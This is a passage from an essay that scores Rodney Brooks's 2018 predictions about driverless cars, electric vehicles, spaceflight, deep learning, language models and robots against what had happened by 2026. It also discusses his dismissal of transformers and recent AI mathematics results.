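Brooks's date looks safe, because Waymo would still need dozens more cities by the end of 2027 to reach 50. The prediction counts individual cities, so Phoenix and Chandler are two cities, as are San Francisco and San Jose, but a few additions like these still leave Waymo far short. Some of its growth is also in places it already serves. In October it began adding nearly 250 square miles in five existing areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

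No competitor is likely to close the gap. Amazon's Zoox runs purpose-built cars without steering wheels in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. It expanded its San Francisco service area in 2026, but Brooks wrote in July that Zoox was "still not really available to the public".

Tesla launched its taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. Musk promised 500 cars there by the end of the year, then cut this to about 60. He also named six more metropolitan areas for 2025, but Tesla opened in none of them. According to Brooks in July 2026, every Tesla taxi still had an employee on board or in a car following behind. If so, Tesla has not yet run a service that meets even his relaxed rule.

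### Other car predictions

Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. In 2021 a critic cited this date as proof that he was a pessimist whose views on driverless cars could be ignored. The share was 1.7% in 2020, so it had to double about four times to reach 30%.

The battery-electric share of US car sales doubled a little over twice in the next five years. It was 7.2% in 2023 and under 8.5% in 2025. The highest quarterly share was 10.5%, in the third quarter of 2025, when buyers hurried to claim a federal tax credit before it ended on 30 September. Brooks marked the prediction correct in July 2026 and called it "probably wildly optimistic".

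Brooks deserves credit for his prediction about electric cars, because people were openly betting against him, but his method does not explain why he was right. He had classed electric cars as an easy technology, and they made up 89% of sales in Norway in 2024, largely because of taxes on petrol cars. Brooks himself says that electrification is a choice a country makes. He could not have predicted what Congress would do about tax credits by considering how much of a technology already exists.

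Brooks's only BY date for cars, the 2031 deadline for a city district without parking or human drivers, is at risk of being missed. He knows of no city that has considered the idea, except perhaps Singapore.

Flying cars raise the same problem of definition as driverless taxis, but Brooks's case is stronger here because he hasn't changed his standard. Companies now use the term for electric helicopters that cannot drive, which his 2018 definition already excluded. None of these had entered commercial service by July 2026. The head of one company told Brooks that it had sold six single-seaters at $4 million each.

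### Spaceflight

The space predictions give a better test of Brooks's judgement, because several have deadlines and it is usually obvious whether a rocket has flown.

| Prediction | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People reach orbit on a US rocket | BY 2021 | Right: SpaceX, May 2020 |
| A second company does the same | BY 2022 | Too optimistic: Boeing, June 2024 |
| A few handfuls of paying suborbital passengers | NET 2020 | Right: tourist flights in 2021 |
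| Suborbital flights more than once a week | NET 2022, BY 2026 | NET right, BY too optimistic |
| Regular paid flights to orbit | NET 2027 | Brooks called it right in July 2026 |
| Two customers fly around the Moon on a Falcon Heavy | NET 2020 | Right, but the trip never happened |
| Cargo lands on Mars for later crews | NET 2026 | Right: none has been launched |
| Regular hyperloop service between two cities | NIML | Brooks called it right in January 2024 |

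Including the 2018 suborbital flight, Brooks set four BY dates for spaceflight and met two. He was too optimistic both times he missed.

Boeing missed Brooks's deadline by about 18 months, although he wrote that it was three years late. Its Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station but came back without them after a series of faults. The astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule, nine months later than planned.

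Virgin Galactic stopped flying in June 2024 to build new vehicles, but weekly flights still looked possible in 2025, when Blue Origin made seven crewed flights and said it was aiming for one a week. In January 2026 Blue Origin paused the programme for two years to focus on landing people on the Moon, after NASA reopened the competition for its lunar lander. Brooks wrote, "It turns out that I was too optimistic." He did not blame Covid, an excuse he had refused to accept from other forecasters.

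The verdict on paid orbital flights is more debatable. The company Axiom sent one group a year to the space station from 2022 to 2025, which is regular in the ordinary sense. Brooks didn't count these flights, mainly because most of the passengers were government astronauts from countries without their own rockets, and because Axiom flew nobody in 2026. Both reasons are sensible, but he didn't define "regular" in his 2018 table.

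SpaceX's promises for the Moon and Mars were much less accurate than Brooks's dates. The billionaire who had paid a deposit for the Moon trip cancelled in 2024. The Mars cargo due in 2022 never left, and by January 2026 SpaceX had missed the launch window for even a 2025 arrival. Brooks now doubts that anyone will land on Mars before 2040, which makes his NET 2032 for people using that cargo look optimistic. He settled the hyperloop prediction 26 years early because he knew of no operating company still working on one. A new company could try before 2050, though nothing suggests that one will succeed.

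Brooks was most surprised by the growth in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which his list had not covered. The rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times by January 2026. Brooks called this growth of 38% a year very high for any complex technology and admitted that he had not foreseen it. His rules of thumb are mostly reasons to expect delay, and they did not help him predict that a machine would spread this quickly once it worked.

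## 2020 to 2026: deep learning, language models and robots

Brooks's table for AI and robotics has 14 entries, and he had marked the first two correct by January 2019. The other twelve are below, with his latest verdict on each and a second verdict based only on what he wrote in 2018.

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict | By the 2018 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular press says the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Right | Too optimistic |
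| Venture capitalists see that deep learning alone won't pay | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic | Impossible to check |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right | Right only if "beyond" refers to fashion |
| Press and researchers outgrow the Turing Test and Asimov's laws | NET 2022 | Right | Right |
| Conversational agent with long-term context | Demo NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic | About right |
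| Robot that carries parcels indoors | Demo NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | Right | Right so far |
| Robot that can get around almost any home | Demo NET 2026, products NET 2030 and NET 2035 | No demo yet | Demo date right, products open |
| Robot that gives old people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | Right | Very likely right |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open | Open |
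| AI with a mouse's ongoing existence; robot like a dog; robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | NET 2030; NET 2048; NIML | Open | Open |

### The end of deep learning

Brooks claimed success for his prediction about the popular press because of one Economist story about AI's limits. One story doesn't meet the prediction's 2018 wording, so the prediction failed.

Brooks had explained in 2018 that he meant the prediction more loosely. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, commented on Brooks's original post that the general idea was "simply not going away". LeCun defined the idea as assembling adjustable blocks and tuning them by gradient methods, which change each setting in the direction that reduces the error. He compared it to the thermal engine, an idea that outlived the steam engine. Brooks replied that the techniques were here to stay and that he had meant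 only that "the hype bubble around them will burst". He predicted that within a few years there would be a new "poster child" for the power of AI, and that applicants to the top graduate schools would mention it more often than deep learning.

The press prediction fails on that reading too, since the bubble had not burst by the end of 2020.

Brooks was harder on himself about venture capitalists. He had predicted that they would not see the need for more than "X + Deep Learning" before 2021, but in January 2021 he decided that many already had. He called the prediction stupid and blamed his frustration with investors. But he named no investor who had changed course, and he had warned in 2018 that nobody would be able to date the change. By January 2025 he was complaining that hype steers venture money "always to something that promises impossibly large payoffs". If that is true, investors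 had learned less than he thought in 2021, and his prediction may not have deserved the red mark.

### "I will swallow my pride"

GPT-3 came out in 2020, and Brooks devoted a rant to it in his next scorecard. He endorsed a comparison with a ouija board, in which people see what they want to see, and wrote that GPT-3's random output would keep it out of any serious product. He also claimed that the idea behind it dated from 1956, when a collection of papers described neural networks that could look up a stored response to any input.

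A reader called this absurd, arguing that training such a network is the hard part and that GPT-3 could do arithmetic and work out what an ambiguous pronoun referred to without being trained specifically for either. Brooks answered that he did not believe "either GPT-3 or transformers will have significant or sustained long term impact". He grouped them with Deep Blue, Watson and other systems once expected to change the world, and said they would never rank with back propagation (the standard way of training neural networks) or deep learning. He promised that if GPT-3 or transformers turned out to be worth anything, "I will swallow my pride and say so".

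Another reader doubted that people would forget transformers so easily, since DeepMind's AlphaFold had used one to predict the shapes of proteins. Brooks told this reader to hold him to his view, adding that he had 29 years to repent.

Brooks was proved wrong much sooner than that. In January 2022 he listed transformers among the candidates for the next big thing, though he thought them less important than people imagined. All the candidates seemed to him derivatives of deep learning, and he wrote that if nothing else arrived, he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade".

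ChatGPT was a month old when Brooks published his next scorecard. He summed up the year in AI as "lots of froth" and suggested that the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, though he doubted that it would last. In *What Will Transformers Transform?*, published in March 2023, he expected the technology behind ChatGPT to produce valuable tools but also cause damage.

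### Did he predict language models?

In January 2024 Brooks decided to "claim victory". Large language models had become the next big thing in 2023, the first year of his predicted range. The key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, had come out in 2017, which fitted his remark that somebody would already have published on it. He admitted to some luck on both counts. The Los Angeles Times reported that the prediction had come true.

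A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* objected that these models are deep learning on a larger scale, so nothing "beyond deep learning" has arrived. This describes the technology correctly, and Brooks himself wrote in January 2026 that LLMs are built on the same sort of networks "with many more layers". He had set himself the same standard in 2022 but did not mention it when he gave himself the good grade.

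Brooks's reply to LeCun is the best defence of his prediction. He was answering a question about the original wording, years before anyone could know the outcome, so the reply deserves more weight than his gloomy aside in 2022. On that reading, the prediction required only that something new become the centre of attention, as ChatGPT certainly did.

The dates are therefore right, but they show less foresight than "victory" suggests. Brooks explained that he had seen many next big things in AI and knew roughly how often they come along. That is a sensible way to forecast, but it doesn't require knowing which technology will win. When he did give a view on that, it was against the technology that won. His 2018 entry also said that many people would claim to have the next big thing before 2023 and that "none of them will pan out". In 2020 GPT-3's admirers were making large claims for transformers,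 and they were closer to the truth about the technology's importance than he was.

Brooks has not made the retraction he promised. He did not mention his earlier statements about transformers in the AI sections of his scorecards for 2023, 2024 and 2025, though in 2025 he called it a surprise that LLMs work as well as they do. He came closest in January 2026, when he asked himself whether he had seen LLMs coming and answered "No and yes". He explained the "no" by saying he'd had no idea what the next big thing would be. That explanation leaves out the fact that he had examined the technology in 2021 and dismissed it.

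The episode also fits badly with the schedule Brooks published in August 2026, in which a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. GPT-3 appeared three years after the first transformer paper. Brooks could answer that the underlying networks are decades old, but then whether the schedule holds depends on which starting date one chooses.

### Talking machines

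Brooks's forecast for conversational agents required an agent that carried "long term context" and did not easily fall into recognizable, repeated patterns. In January 2024 he credited ChatGPT with avoiding such patterns, but not with carrying long-term context, because its only updatable memory was the text of the current conversation. Two years later, after the 2025 date for deployment had passed, he wrote that he had been too optimistic.

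By then the products had gained memory features. OpenAI began testing one for ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it in April 2025 to draw on a user's past chats. Google and Anthropic added similar features to their assistants. The software saves notes or searches old conversations, then adds what it finds to the model's input without changing the model itself.

Brooks wrote in January 2026 that an agent would also need some form of episodic memory and probably continuous updating of the model, so that it "talks like it understands the flow of human worlds". His 2018 entry includes none of these requirements, so he marked himself down by a stricter standard than the one he had set. Saved notes are a crude form of long-term context, but millions of people had an assistant that used them by 2025, so his original dates look about right. If anything, he was too generous about the other condition,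 since anybody who reads much chatbot prose learns to recognise its repeated patterns.

Brooks had hoped that people would stop measuring AI by the Turing Test (whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation) and by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and he also counted this hope as fulfilled. His evidence was that the test was largely missing from press coverage of ChatGPT. He gave no evidence about Asimov's laws.

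### Robots that carry, climb and lift

The robot entries have caused fewer arguments, mostly because so little has happened. Brooks rejects evidence such as a 2019 film that Ford made with a humanoid robot company, in which a two-legged robot gets out of a van and takes a parcel to a front door. When a reader offered the film in 2021 as a possible laboratory demonstration, Brooks compared it to a Star Trek episode and listed the problems a real demonstration would have to solve. The van must choose a parking place that suits the house. The robot must find its own way out of the van, decide where a person would expect to find the parcel, and cope with dogs and people on the path. If it falls, it must get up and pick up the parcel again. Brooks thought only planning the route was within reach in 2021.

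In January 2026 he wrote that nobody had demonstrated anything of the kind, which was slightly too strong. In 2025 the Swiss company Rivr and the delivery firm Veho began a trial in Austin, Texas, of a wheeled, four-legged robot that carries parcels from a van to the doorstep. But the prediction requires a robot that puts the parcel inside the front door, and a trial in 2025 would have been consistent with its NET 2025 date anyway. In July 2026 Brooks settled the date for deployed systems (NET 2028) 18 months early. He noted that even the food delivery robots already in use involve at least three people per delivery: one to load the food, the customer to take it out, and a remote operator for emergencies.

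At the same time, he made an early judgement on his prediction about care of the elderly, which was for a robot that could help with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. In January he knew of laboratory demonstrations of single tasks, but by July he had seen none that "works again and again". The difficulty is partly mechanical, because a carer has to support a person's weight and respond as it shifts. According to Brooks, no current robot can sense and control forces well enough to do that safely. Makers of humanoids are building lighter machines, which do less damage when they fall, but a light machine can't hold up a frail adult. His early judgement on the prediction looks safe. He blames himself for having expected governments to fund the basic research.

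The home navigation entry is harder to judge. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that no suitable robot had coped with a cluttered home and "even a single step". Amazon's Astro could map an unfamiliar house within minutes, but it ran on wheels and could not handle steps. Brooks refused to count small four-legged robots, which had come closest. In *GOAT*, Matthew Chang and colleagues (2023) sent robots, including the four-legged Spot, to find objects in nine homes. The robots succeeded in 83% of 675 attempts. But the system planned its routes on a flat map, while the prediction includes stairs, and nine homes are far from "just about any US home". Brooks's NET 2026 therefore holds even if four-legged robots count.

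Brooks is less confident about the products, which he predicted for no earlier than 2030 and 2035, and says both dates are in danger of being too optimistic. He is right to be cautious, because one of his own rules of robotics, which he restated in 2025, is that a robot needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time. If the demonstration came in 2026, a reliable product would arrive no earlier than 2036.

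Hands have improved least. In 2018 Brooks complained that deployed robot hands had not progressed in forty years, and in January 2026 he reported that only suction grippers had become much better. A suction cup changes shape to fit whatever it touches, so the software only has to choose where to place it. A hand with fingers must control many small forces at once, and Brooks thinks companies are training such hands on the wrong data, mainly pictures of people at work, which contain no information about touch. In 2025 he predicted that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He had earlier predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available BY 2040, adding "I hope!", so the newer prediction leaves less than four years for that to happen.

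### Humanoids

The 2018 list has no entry for humanoid robots, because Brooks did not expect them to matter. In January 2024 he predicted that they would play no significant role for at least another 25 years. Companies have since raised billions of dollars to build them, and one chief executive has forecast that they will be in 10% of American households by 2030.

In January 2026 Brooks gave several reasons to doubt such forecasts. Companies release videos of robots handling objects by themselves, but at live demonstrations a person controls them remotely. The robots' batteries last minutes, and they can't get up after a fall. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but this is a poor safety device for a robot that must balance to stay upright. Six months later he dismissed demonstrations in tidy, empty rooms as "humanoid theater".

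Brooks has a commercial interest in this dispute, because his company Robust.AI sells wheeled robots to warehouses and humanoid makers want the same market. He has also built more humanoids than most of his opponents, including thousands for factories while at Rethink Robotics. Some of those opponents now agree with him. He quotes a Wall Street Journal story from December 2025 in which the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics said that his company was still trying to make a humanoid "that does useful work".

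### Mathematics, and the case that nearly everyone was too cautious

In January 2020 Brooks called the achievements of machine learning "rather pathetic" compared with what a young person learns using a 20-watt brain. By 2026 that judgement no longer held, at least for work that consists of thinking and writing.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify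 and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

These results also count against Brooks's January 2025 argument that LLMs are often "essentially looking up the question in the weights", the numbers that store what a network has learned. An open problem has no published answer to look up. His 2018 prediction of "point solutions for a long, long time to come", meaning separate systems for separate jobs, also looks weaker, since Fable is a general-purpose model that also writes software. His point about energy holds up better, since a brain still runs on 20 watts and the data centres behind these models need power stations.

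Brooks has worried since 2020 that he was too optimistic, and in January 2026 he still thought so overall. Benjamin Todd reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AI forecasters after scoring 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

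The two men were mostly forecasting different things. Todd looked at measures such as test scores and revenue, which can rise as soon as a company releases a better model. Brooks's dated entries are mainly about machines that have to work on streets, in houses and in orbit, and none of the 43 concerns mathematics or programming. His undated remarks are broader, and in January 2025 he wrote that "we are not on the verge of replacing scientists with AI programs". AI has not replaced scientists, but less than two years later it was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.
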